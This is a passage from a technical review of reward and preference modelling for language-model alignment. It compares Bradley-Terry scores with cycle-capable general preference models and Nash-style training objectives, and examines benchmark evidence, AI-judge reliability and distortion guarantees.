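The classifier's main gains, 6.5 and 7 points, were on reasoning (mathematics and programming questions). The comparison may even understate its advantage, because Ye and colleagues had tuned the training settings mainly for Bradley-Terry. But cycles probably don't explain these gains, because each question pairs a correct solution with a wrong one. A more plausible explanation is that a classifier can compare two solutions line by line and find where they diverge, whereas a reward model must evaluate each solution alone.

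GPM does not have this advantage, because it produces each response's vector without access to the other response. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the larger model, the best version of GPM scored 5 points higher than Bradley-Terry on chat and 1 point lower on reasoning. If both kinds of model did better because they could represent cycles, we would expect them to improve on similar questions.

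### Whether cycles explain the gains

Neither benchmark can give a model credit for predicting a cycle. A RewardBench prompt has one better response and one worse response, so a reward model could get a perfect result by scoring the better one 1 and the other 0. The same scoring works with one correct response and three incorrect ones. When a more flexible model does better, it has learned to identify the designated answers more reliably, which could happen for many reasons.

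Reward models in practice agree with only about 70 percent of human preference labels, which Ye and colleagues suggest may also count against Bradley-Terry. Disagreement among people could produce the same figure. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one response in a typical pair, even a perfect preference model would match a single annotator's choice only 70 percent of the time.

The training data are also a poor source of cycles. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward-model datasets typically compare each response only once. Such data cannot contain a cycle, but a model could still infer one by combining comparisons from different prompts. If annotators preferred concise answers to detailed ones on some prompts, detailed answers to friendly ones on others, and friendly answers to concise ones on the rest, a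 GPM might predict a cycle among three such answers to a new prompt, even though nobody had compared those three answers with one another.

#### What the cyclic part contains

HRC has separate terms for scores and cycles, but it doesn't measure cycles directly because the cyclic term can also contain a ranking. The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if each response's average advantage over the others, according to that term alone, is zero.

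In HRC, this condition holds if the arrows average to zero, as they do when they point evenly in all directions. If they bunch together on one side of the circle, the responses at the clockwise end beat most of the others, so the term meant to represent cycles ranks the responses. Huang and colleagues computed the average arrow for the version of HRC with the small base model and two-number vectors. It was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, which has a length of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (all pointing the same way). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be capturing some transitive preferences.

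Researchers could separate the two parts after training. For several responses to one prompt, let $a_i$ be the average of $c(i,j)$ over all the responses $j$, including $i$ itself. Then

$$c(i,j) = (a_i - a_j) + \tilde{c}(i,j).$$

The difference $a_i - a_j$ counts as part of the scores, and only the remainder $\tilde{c}$ is cyclic. Even a large remainder would not prove that the model predicts a majority cycle, for the same reason that a large cyclic share of human votes does not prove that those votes contain one.

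Umer, Mohsin and colleagues use GPM as a reward during training in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They say that a model with three planes roughly separates helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. This interpretation doesn't involve cycles, since a plane that distinguishes accurate responses from inaccurate ones could simply rank them. If this interpretation is right, GPM does better because several numbers describe quality in more detail than one, whether or not anyone's preferences are circular.

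To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a two-number GPM whose arrows must all stay within the same half of the circle. This model could not represent a cycle, but it could still represent preferences that are transitive but not additive. If it matched the accuracy of an unrestricted GPM, cycles would not be responsible for the gain over Bradley-Terry.

### The cost of extra flexibility

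If real preferences fit a set of scores, a model that allows for cycles can make larger errors than one that assumes scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* compares two ways of estimating preferences among $K$ responses when the true preferences follow scores and each pair gets the same number of votes. One method estimates each pair separately, and the other estimates a score for each response from all $K-1$ of its comparisons. The bound on the largest error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times higher for the separate estimates, or about ten times higher with 100 responses. Training can then steer the policy toward responses that the preference model rates too highly.

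GPM and pairwise classifiers should do better than this worst case, because a neural network learns from similar responses and prompts instead of treating every pair as unrelated. The result still shows that scores have an advantage, since every comparison involving a response helps to predict its other comparisons.

A reward model can also be wrong about the probabilities and still be useful. Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to rank responses correctly, which is enough for choosing the best of several samples. A correct ranking is not enough for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap between scores affects the policy. Their argument also assumes that each response has a true score, so it does not apply to circular preferences.

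*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly intransitive preferences, and focuses on improving the data. The developers repeatedly train a reward model, test it on human-verified comparisons, and collect more examples similar to those it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. They say that these difficult areas contain cycles, near ties and misleading correlations, but their procedure does not distinguish among the three. More labels can resolve a near tie or correct a misleading correlation, but they would not remove a real cycle. The developers leave it to future work to use the same data to train a model that can represent cycles.

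## Training experiments that compare the resulting policies

A more accurate preference model is useful only if the policy trained on it gives better answers. Several groups have trained such policies, but many of their comparisons change more than one variable at once.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The methods differ in their preference model, which is either Bradley-Terry or general, and in their objective, which is either to maximize reward (or beat a fixed opponent) or to find a Nash equilibrium. A complete experiment would train a policy with each of the four combinations. If cycles are the reason to use a Nash objective, its advantage should be larger with a general preference model, which can represent cycles, than with Bradley-Terry, which cannot. An equal advantage with both models would need another explanation.

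The training runs being compared should use the same starting policy, prompts, comparisons for training the preference model, number of responses sampled per prompt and number of training rounds. The number of rounds matters because Nash methods usually work online, with new responses from the current policy in each round, while direct preference optimization, in its basic form, trains on a fixed dataset. If an online Nash method performs better, the reason may be the new data, because new comparisons can correct a response wrongly ranked first even when preferences contain no cycle.

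The experiments come from four groups. Three appeared earlier in this report, and the fourth is Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), who wrote *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table sorts the four groups' comparisons by what each one changes.

| Comparison | What differs | Could cycles explain a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, tasks with cycles | Nothing; one method only | No rival to compare |
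| Swamy and colleagues, robot tasks without cycles | Reward model or direct comparisons | No |
| Munos and colleagues, RLHF or Nash | Preference model and objective | Yes, but so could much else |
| Munos and colleagues, fixed or moving opponent | Opponent | Yes, but so could the penalty |
| Zhang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry or GPM | Preference model | Yes, but so could length |
| Zhang and colleagues, two updates with Bradley-Terry | Update rule | No |
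| Huang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry, GPM or HRC | Preference model | Yes, but so could better scores |
| Huang and colleagues, HRC with or without a schedule | Weights on scores and cycles | Yes, but so could larger scores |

### Tasks built to contain a cycle

When researchers construct the preferences themselves, they can calculate the Nash policy and check whether training finds it. Swamy and colleagues did this with three options and three groups of simulated raters, each of which cared about only one pair of options. Each group's preferences were consistent, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. By the earlier rule for three-way cycles, the Nash policy chooses each option with probability equal to the share of raters who care only about the other two.

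The algorithm rewards each choice by how often it beats the learner's recent choices, here the last 1,000. Across several mixtures of raters, the learner's choices, averaged over 50 million steps, matched the Nash policy almost exactly.

In a second task, a simulated four-legged robot walks across a flat surface. Each final position loses to those slightly further around a circle, and positions far from the center beat those near it, up to a set radius. By symmetry, the ideal policy spreads its final positions evenly around the circle. The robot's final positions covered the whole circle over the course of training, but they did so by moving around it as each version of the policy shifted toward positions that beat the previous ones.

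Developers normally release one version of a model, not an average of every version from training. A version of the robot that always stops near one point on the circle would lose to a rival that stops slightly ahead. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium, which is weaker than saying that the latest one does. (They note that other algorithms can guarantee this for the latest policy, and the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues has such a guarantee for the game with a KL penalty.)

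Self-play can find an equilibrium on these tasks, but the researchers report no reward-model run on either, so the results don't show that reward-based training would fail. The researchers prove that a single round of reward maximization can miss the equilibrium, but say that repeated rounds, with fresh comparisons each time, might reach it on average.

Their comparisons with a reward model use preferences without cycles. In one set of robot-control tasks, the preferred attempt was the one with the higher true reward. Both methods could request new comparisons throughout training and used the same learning algorithm and network sizes. Self-play learned at least as quickly as the reward model, and sometimes faster. It also tolerated more noise. On average, its performance fell to the reward model's level only when an extra 10 percentage points of its preferences were randomly reversed.

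Cycles cannot explain this advantage, since a score fits the underlying preferences perfectly. One cause may be that the reward model had to estimate the value of each movement from comparisons of entire attempts. A reward model for language usually scores a whole response, so this problem may not arise.

### Summaries and a moving opponent

Munos and colleagues trained 13 policies to summarize text, all from the same starting model. They trained one with ordinary RLHF and the other 12 with a general preference model and different opponents. PaLM 2 Large, a language model, then compared every pair of policies, counting the starting model as one of them.

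The table covers five of the policies. In Nash-MD, the main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy, and the number is the weight on the starting policy.

| Policy | Win rate against the starting policy | Worst win rate against any other policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 40.2% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, 0.125 | 98.2% | 53.0% |
| Nash-MD, 0.375 | 98.7% | 47.0% |
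| Fixed opponent (the starting policy) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

RLHF does best against the starting policy but loses to Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125, which beats all 13 other policies. RLHF would have ranked first if the starting policy had been the only opponent.

This result doesn't show that the Nash objective is better than reward maximization, because the RLHF policy also used a different preference model. Munos and colleagues say this makes a fair comparison difficult, and they didn't tune the training settings for each method. The comparison also included 12 Nash policies but only one RLHF policy, which gave the Nash approach more chances to produce the best policy.

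The comparison between training against a fixed opponent and training against a moving one is better controlled, because both policies used the same preference model and settings. Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 beat the policy trained against the fixed opponent 83.7 percent of the time. Surprisingly, it also beat the fixed opponent more often, winning 98.2 percent of the time compared with 94.3 percent for the policy trained to beat that opponent.

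The KL penalty might explain that, but a cycle does not. Once a policy wins 94 percent of its contests, it can gain at most 6 more percentage points, which may not justify a larger penalty. A policy that plays against something close to itself wins only about half the time, so it still has much more to gain by improving. This is a practical reason to use a moving opponent even if preferences are transitive.

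The full results do contain cycles. In one, RLHF beat self-play 51.1 percent of the time, self-play beat a policy averaged over another Nash run 51.2 percent of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0 percent of the time. Margins this small could easily come from judging errors. The cycle also doesn't change the winner, because Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 beat all three.

### Changing only the preference model

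Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the preference model. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with either Bradley-Terry or GPM, their vector-based preference model. They used two sizes of preference model and two ways of updating the policy, which gives four pairs of training runs. Each pair was compared after every round, for 12 comparisons in total.

One update was SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. For each prompt, the current policy generates several responses, and the preference model estimates each response's average probability of beating the others. Training then makes the responses with high averages more likely. The other update, General Preference Optimization (GPO), averages log-odds instead of probabilities.

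The researchers tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. AI judges tend to favor longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would do if this preference had no effect. After the third round, the results were:

| Preference model size and update | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
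|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

In the first row, the average answer length was 2,498 with GPM and 2,136 with Bradley-Terry. GPM raised the raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.8 points, but lowered the length-controlled win rate in 10 of them, for an average loss of 1.5 points. The 12 results are not independent, because each run's third round builds on its first two.

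Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may rightly score comprehensive answers higher, and that the length adjustment then penalizes those answers. People may indeed prefer some of the longer answers, but GPM may also have learned a stronger bias toward length from its training data. Neither explanation involves cycles. Having people compare the two policies' answers directly would help to distinguish between these explanations.

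In a further experiment, the researchers reduced the influence of length during training. After one round, GPM and Bradley-Terry had almost the same length-controlled win rate, at 45.55 and 45.51 percent. GPM's answers were still 8 percent longer, and its raw win rate was about 5 points higher.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, GPM scored higher in 4 of the 12 comparisons, all with the smaller preference model. The run with the longest answers scored 7.54, below the starting model's 8.03.

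### The same updates without any cycles

The Bradley-Terry runs also isolate the effect of the training procedure, because a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles. With the smaller Bradley-Terry model, three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.07 to 40.01 percent. This gain of about 17 points is far larger than any difference between the two preference models. A Nash-style update can therefore improve a policy substantially even when its preference model cannot represent cycles.

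It would be wrong to credit the whole gain to the game, though, because ordinary reward maximization with fresh responses might do as well. GPO with a Bradley-Terry model comes close to testing this. The average log-odds of response $i$ against all $K$ sampled responses, including itself, are

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_i-r_k)=r_i-\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. The update therefore favors a response according to how far its score exceeds the average. In the ideal case, the new policy is

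$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the reward-maximization solution from earlier, with the previous round's policy as the reference. Under Bradley-Terry, then, GPO is online reward maximization under another name.

With the same Bradley-Terry models, GPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SPPO in five of six comparisons. For example, after the first round with the larger model, GPO scored 36.32 percent and SPPO 32.20 percent. So these runs provide no evidence that a Nash-style update is better than reward maximization when both use the same scores.

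They don't show that it is worse either. Log-odds can be much larger than win probabilities, so GPO may have moved the policy further in each round. The number of rounds also matters because, under the formula, three ideal rounds with the same scores are equivalent to one round with a third of the penalty weight, measured from the original policy. Even after the same number of rounds, two methods can end up at very different distances from the starting model, so a fair test should also compare them at the same KL divergence.

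### Scores, cycles and a changing schedule

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds of SPPO, using Bradley-Terry, GPM or HRC, their model that adds ordinary scores to a GPM term. They sampled five responses per prompt and used the same training settings throughout. They also tested HRC with a schedule that changes the weights of its two parts:

$$s_t=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{score}}+\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

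Here $t$ is the training round, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the schedule favors the scores. The table gives the results after the third round. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Preference model | Training signal | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
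|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| 2B | GPM | 40.25% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| 2B | HRC | 43.00% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| 2B | HRC with schedule | 44.75% | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| 8B | Bradley-Terry | 40.56% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
| 8B | GPM | 41.14% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| 8B | HRC | 40.62% | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| 8B | HRC with schedule | 41.90% | 44.7% | 7.86 |

GPM did slightly better here than in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than Bradley-Terry's in five of the six comparisons across all rounds, by at most 1.6 points, and its answers were only 1 to 6 percent longer.

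The best Arena-Hard result, 46.8 percent, is 5.9 points above the Bradley-Terry result. Replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC accounts for 2.7 of those points, and adding the schedule accounts for the other 3.2. With the larger preference model, the same two changes add only 0.9 and 0.1 points. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points. The difference between two policies on the same prompts may have a smaller standard error, but a difference of 1 point is still weak evidence.

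The schedule is an odd way to show the value of cycles, because it reduces their weight. With the published setting of $\lambda=1$, the first round doubles the scores and gives the cyclic term zero weight. Even in the third round, the cyclic term has only 42 percent of its normal weight, while the scores have 158 percent. Larger scores also make the predicted win probabilities more extreme, which could strengthen the update even without a cyclic term. The researchers could check this by repeating the run with the same score weights and no cyclic term in any round.

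They did try other values of $\lambda$ with the larger preference model. The starting policy had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 33.13 percent.

| λ | Weight on scores, rounds 1 to 3 | Weight on cyclic term, rounds 1 to 3 | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
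| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

In the first row, the win rate rose by 4 points even though training penalized high scores in every round and relied entirely on the cyclic term. A purely cyclic term could hardly cause this rise, since it gives no response an advantage on average. The term probably also contains an ordinary ranking of quality, as its unevenly spread vectors already suggested.

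In the last row, training reversed every preference in the cyclic term, and the resulting policy scored within half a point of the one trained with both parts at their normal weight. Either the cycles contribute little to this policy or AlpacaEval can't detect their contribution.

Huang and colleagues also trained a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, which reached 52.20 percent with HRC and the schedule, compared with 48.79 percent with Bradley-Terry. The two setups differ in both the preference model and the schedule, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

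### How far to trust the AI judges

All the language-model results above depend on AI judges, and the choice of judge can change a win rate substantially. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with SPPO and the smaller Bradley-Terry model had a length-controlled win rate of 40.01 percent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 66.81 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The comparison between preference models was more stable. With GPT-4o-mini, GPM again had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, and it had the lower length-controlled win rate in 8, compared with 10 under GPT-4 Turbo.

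Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments against one person's on 500 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 88 percent. That is high, but many of the differences between methods are only 1 to 3 points, and GPT-4o-mini's errors could produce a difference that small if they favored one policy's style.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini ranked the final policies in the same order as GPT-4o-mini, with HRC and its schedule first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry last. The gap between first and last was 0.9 points with GPT-4.1 and 3.1 with GPT-5-mini. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three models come from one company and may share biases.

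### Measuring the worst case

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard could not show the promised benefit of a Nash policy even with a perfect judge, because each uses a single fixed opponent. Each response to a prompt gets one score, its probability of beating the opponent's answer. These scores rank the responses, so the best policy for the benchmark always gives the highest-ranked response. A developer who cared only about AlpacaEval should therefore train against GPT-4 Turbo's answers rather than look for an equilibrium.

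A Nash policy instead guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against every rival. In the earlier example of a true cycle, a policy that always answers A would score higher than the Nash mixture on a benchmark whose opponent is an even mix of the three answers, even though A loses to C.

The theorems in these papers concern the worst case. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by its duality gap, which in this game is

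$$\text{gap}(\pi)=2\left(\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The gap is zero if no rival wins more than half the time. They prove that the gap for the average policy over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but their experiments run for three rounds and report win rates for individual policies, not for the average policy.

Researchers can estimate the gap by comparing every pair of policies, as Munos and colleagues did, and taking each policy's lowest win rate. Their RLHF policy won 40.2 percent of comparisons against its strongest rival, so its gap is at least 0.196 with PaLM 2 as the judge. No tested rival beat Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125, so the table gives no evidence of a gap for that policy. Adding mixtures of the existing policies as opponents would not change either result, because a win rate against a mixture is an average of the win rates against its members.

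A small table can still omit a strong rival. Suppose coding and writing prompts are equally common, and a policy wins 40 percent of the time on coding and 60 percent on writing against rival A, but 60 percent on coding and 40 percent on writing against rival B. It draws with both rivals overall, but a rival that answers coding prompts like A and writing prompts like B would beat it 60 percent of the time. Researchers should look for the strongest rival on each type of prompt. They could also freeze each finished policy and train a new one to beat it, using the same training budget each time.

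A policy's worst observed win rate also exaggerates its weakness when the data are noisy. If a policy had a true win rate of 50 percent against each of 13 rivals and was compared with each on 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval, its worst observed win rate would typically be about 47 percent. To avoid this bias, researchers can use one set of prompts to identify the strongest rival and a separate set to measure the win rate against it.

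Judging the policies with the preference model from training would show whether the algorithm came close to the equilibrium of the game that model defines, while human votes would show whether people prefer the result. An AI judge could help find the strongest rival cheaply. About 1,100 human votes on separate prompts would then be enough to distinguish a 47 percent win rate from 50 percent.

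## Whether a Nash equilibrium is the right response to a cycle

Even a real cycle does not determine what the model should answer. Suppose the annotators in the earlier example are the model's users: 40 percent rank the responses A, B, C, 35 percent B, C, A, and 25 percent C, A, B. Whichever single answer a developer chooses, at least 60 percent of users would prefer the same alternative. The Nash policy, which answers A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent, is the only policy that no other policy beats.

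### What the mixture guarantees

The Nash policy also avoids mixing in bad responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties and no penalty, it uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property Smith consistency.

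The claim that mixing preserves diversity is weaker. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest counterexample. If slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives that response, as does reward maximization, so the minority has no influence on the answer.

Even in a cycle, the mixture doesn't follow the sizes of the groups. In the annotator example, the 35 percent of users who like B best see it 20 percent of the time, while the 25 percent who like C best see it 30 percent of the time. C's share depends on how decisively A beats B. The shares can also change abruptly. With groups of 49, 30 and 21 percent, the Nash policy answers C 40 percent of the time. If 2 percent of users move from the second group to the first, it always answers A.

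Changing the game's payoffs does not solve this in general. Shi and colleagues look for a game whose only equilibrium is a chosen target policy, such as one that gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its Bradley-Terry score. They assume that the payoff between two different responses depends smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities, that a response's payoff against itself is constant, and that neither rule depends on the number of responses. They prove that no such payoff works for every target. The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which can make a large difference. For example, under Bradley-Terry, ordinary reward maximization with a uniform reference policy and a KL penalty weight of 1 produces exactly the $e^{r}$ target.

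#### Matching the sizes of the groups

Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which ties a response's probability to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise votes don't determine these shares, because different populations can produce the same votes, but they do set upper limits. People who like a response best choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate, $u_i$. The method uses these limits as weights:

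$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the annotator example, the lowest win rates are 40, 35 and 25 percent, which add up to 100, so the policy matches the group sizes exactly. These rates usually add up to more than 100 percent, and a response is then guaranteed only a probability of its supporters' share divided by the total. The method also limits strategic voting, since a group with a share $w$ of the population cannot raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences.

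The proportional policy has a lower win rate. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group a positive fraction of its proportional share and also always choose the Condorcet winner. In their test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a random choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the Nash policy and 78 percent for reward maximization. An adjustable version can move gradually toward the majority's choice.

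A larger problem for language models is the number of possible responses. Suppose the good responses have limits that add up to 100 percent, and there are also 100 poor responses, each with a lowest win rate of 2 percent. The poor responses would receive two-thirds of the probability. The Nash policy would give them none if every good response beats every poor one.

### Cycles that come from mistakes

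If a cycle comes from labeling errors, as in the earlier example about city populations, the developer should correct the labels instead of training a model to mix the answers.

Nash training tolerates some errors. Shi and colleagues replace each preference probability $t$ in the game with a payoff $\Psi(t)$, which can represent a preference model's distorted estimate. Without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium always picks the Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when

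$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for}\ t \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for}\ t < \tfrac12.$$

The model's predicted percentages can therefore be badly wrong as long as it correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair. If the payoff $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, Smith consistency also requires $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$. A classifier with position bias can violate this condition, but averaging its predictions over both orders of the two responses restores it.

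These theorems do not help when an error reverses a majority, which is how false cycles arise. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C 60 percent of the time each, and A to C 52 percent of the time. A preference model estimates the first two correctly but estimates that C beats A 51 percent of the time. The Nash policy for this model answers A 48 percent of the time, B 5 percent and C 48 percent. An error of three points moves nearly half the probability to C, the worst response. Scores fitted to the same estimates, with every pair equally common, would still put A first, because they combine the evidence from all the comparisons.

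The damage is small when measured by win rates. If every estimated probability is within three points of the truth, the Nash policy must win at least 47 percent of the time against any rival. Here its worst result is 48.6 percent, against a policy that always answers A. But a small loss in win rate can accompany a large loss in quality. People may split 52 to 48 between a correct answer and a wrong one because the mistake is hard to spot.

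Developers cannot always tell which cycles are errors, so some erroneous cycles will remain after they improve the labels. When a question has a correct answer, they have good reason to check the responses for correctness directly before accepting a mixture of them.

### When each user sees one answer

The Nash guarantee holds only on average, over many users and random draws, but a person who asks once gets one answer. In the annotator example, that answer is the user's favorite 34.5 percent of the time and their least favorite just as often. Always answering A would give more people their favorite.

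*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a game in which the players move in turn. One policy, the Leader, gives an answer. Another, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to give a better one. Without penalties, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot|y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the Leader and $\omega$ the Follower. In the Nash game, the opponent has to choose without seeing the actual answer, so randomizing helps. Here the Follower can respond to whatever answer the Leader draws, so the Leader gains nothing from randomizing and can always give the response with the highest lowest win rate.

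In the annotator example, the Leader answers A, whose lowest win rate is 40 percent. The Follower answers C if it sees A, A if it sees B, and B if it sees C. The table compares the first answers under each objective, assuming there is no penalty and every pair is equally common in the reward model's data.

| Objective | Probability of A, B, C | Lowest win rate against any rival | Users who get their favorite | Users who get their least favorite |
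|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 0, 100, 0% | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Nash | 50, 20, 30% | 50% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100, 0, 0% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Population-proportional | 40, 35, 25% | 47% | 34.5% | 33% |

The Nash policy has the best worst-case win rate, but it is not the best at giving people their favorite answer or at sparing them their least favorite.

A user who can ask again may do better with the Stackelberg pair. It shows A, then C, then B, so 65 percent of users see their favorite within two attempts and everyone does within three. With independent draws from the Nash policy, 55 percent do within two attempts and 69 percent within three. But a developer could show A, then B, then C, and 75 percent of users would see their favorite within two attempts. The Follower picks C second because most people prefer it to A, but among people who dislike A,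 more have B as their favorite than C.

The researchers tested the method on a small Qwen model, using preferences learned from human ratings of five attributes. According to the preference model, the Leader did about as well as a Nash-trained policy, winning 50.3 percent of comparisons. The Follower beat its own Leader 60.5 percent of the time and the Nash policy 59.4 percent. A second attempt can fix mistakes in the first, so these gains don't require cycles, but they do require generating an extra response. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.6 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the Leader. But on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the Follower's accuracy was about 10 points lower.

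### Strength of preference

Neither objective can account for how strongly people feel, because votes do not record it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of five people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. The Nash policy always answers Z, the majority favorite. Reward maximization chooses X, which is everyone's first or second choice. X is the better answer on average if the two people strongly dislike Z and the other three only slightly prefer it to X, but it may not be if those three strongly prefer Z.

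*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that an algorithm cannot always select the model people would most prefer if it learns only which response won each comparison, however many comparisons it has. Among other things, the data do not show how people would weigh a better answer to one prompt against a worse answer to another.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, raise the related problem that two policies can have the same average win rate even though one occasionally gives terrible answers. They replace the average in the Nash game with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and prove that the game with a KL penalty still has a single equilibrium. They report better results on safety without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate. The method still uses preference probabilities, so it can protect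 against answers that often lose but cannot measure how much a particular person dislikes an answer.

#### How much value votes can miss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much worse the outcome can be because this information is missing. They assume that each user assigns every response a value $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(b(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The number $b$, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The analysis covers one prompt and, in its main form, unlimited comparisons.

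A method's distortion is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. For the Nash policy, it is

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99 percent of comparisons, $b$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. The Nash policy then always achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average value.

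The proof compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average value. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average value. For any two policies,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12 \;\le\; b\big(L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(b)-\frac12}{b}.$$

The Nash policy ties with or beats the best policy, so the left side cannot be negative when $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi'$ is the best one. The best policy's value is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $L/\ell$ equals the formula above.

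When there are many responses, no method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per user. Suppose about 19 percent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With $b=4.6$, every contest is a tie. A has an average value of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the votes.

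Without a KL constraint, reward maximization has a higher worst-case distortion than the Nash policy, but no more than the square of the Nash policy's, which is about 5.5 in this example. Reward maximization can still do better for a particular population, as it would if the two people strongly disliked Z.

### Different answers for different groups

If a cycle comes from disagreement among groups, a developer who knows each user's group can remove it. In the annotator example, the model would give each user their type's favorite answer among A, B and C. A separate score for each type would be enough, without a game.

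Developers could also score attributes such as accuracy and brevity separately, then add the scores using fixed weights. Each response would then have a single total score, which would remove a cycle that arose because annotators judged one pair on accuracy and another on brevity. If people want different weights, the developer still has to decide whose to use.

In practice, a developer may know a user's age or profession but not their preferences among three particular answers. People within each group then still disagree, and their combined preferences can still form cycles. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies the Nash idea to this situation. Its method trains one policy that takes a user's groups as input. The aim is that, within every listed group, people do not on average prefer any fixed policy to this one by much.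 The method doesn't train a separate Nash policy for each group because groups can overlap, and someone in two groups can get only one answer.

As the number of comparisons grows, the worst-case distortion within each group approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. This distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, if a group's members share a favorite response and the KL constraint allows the policy to choose it.

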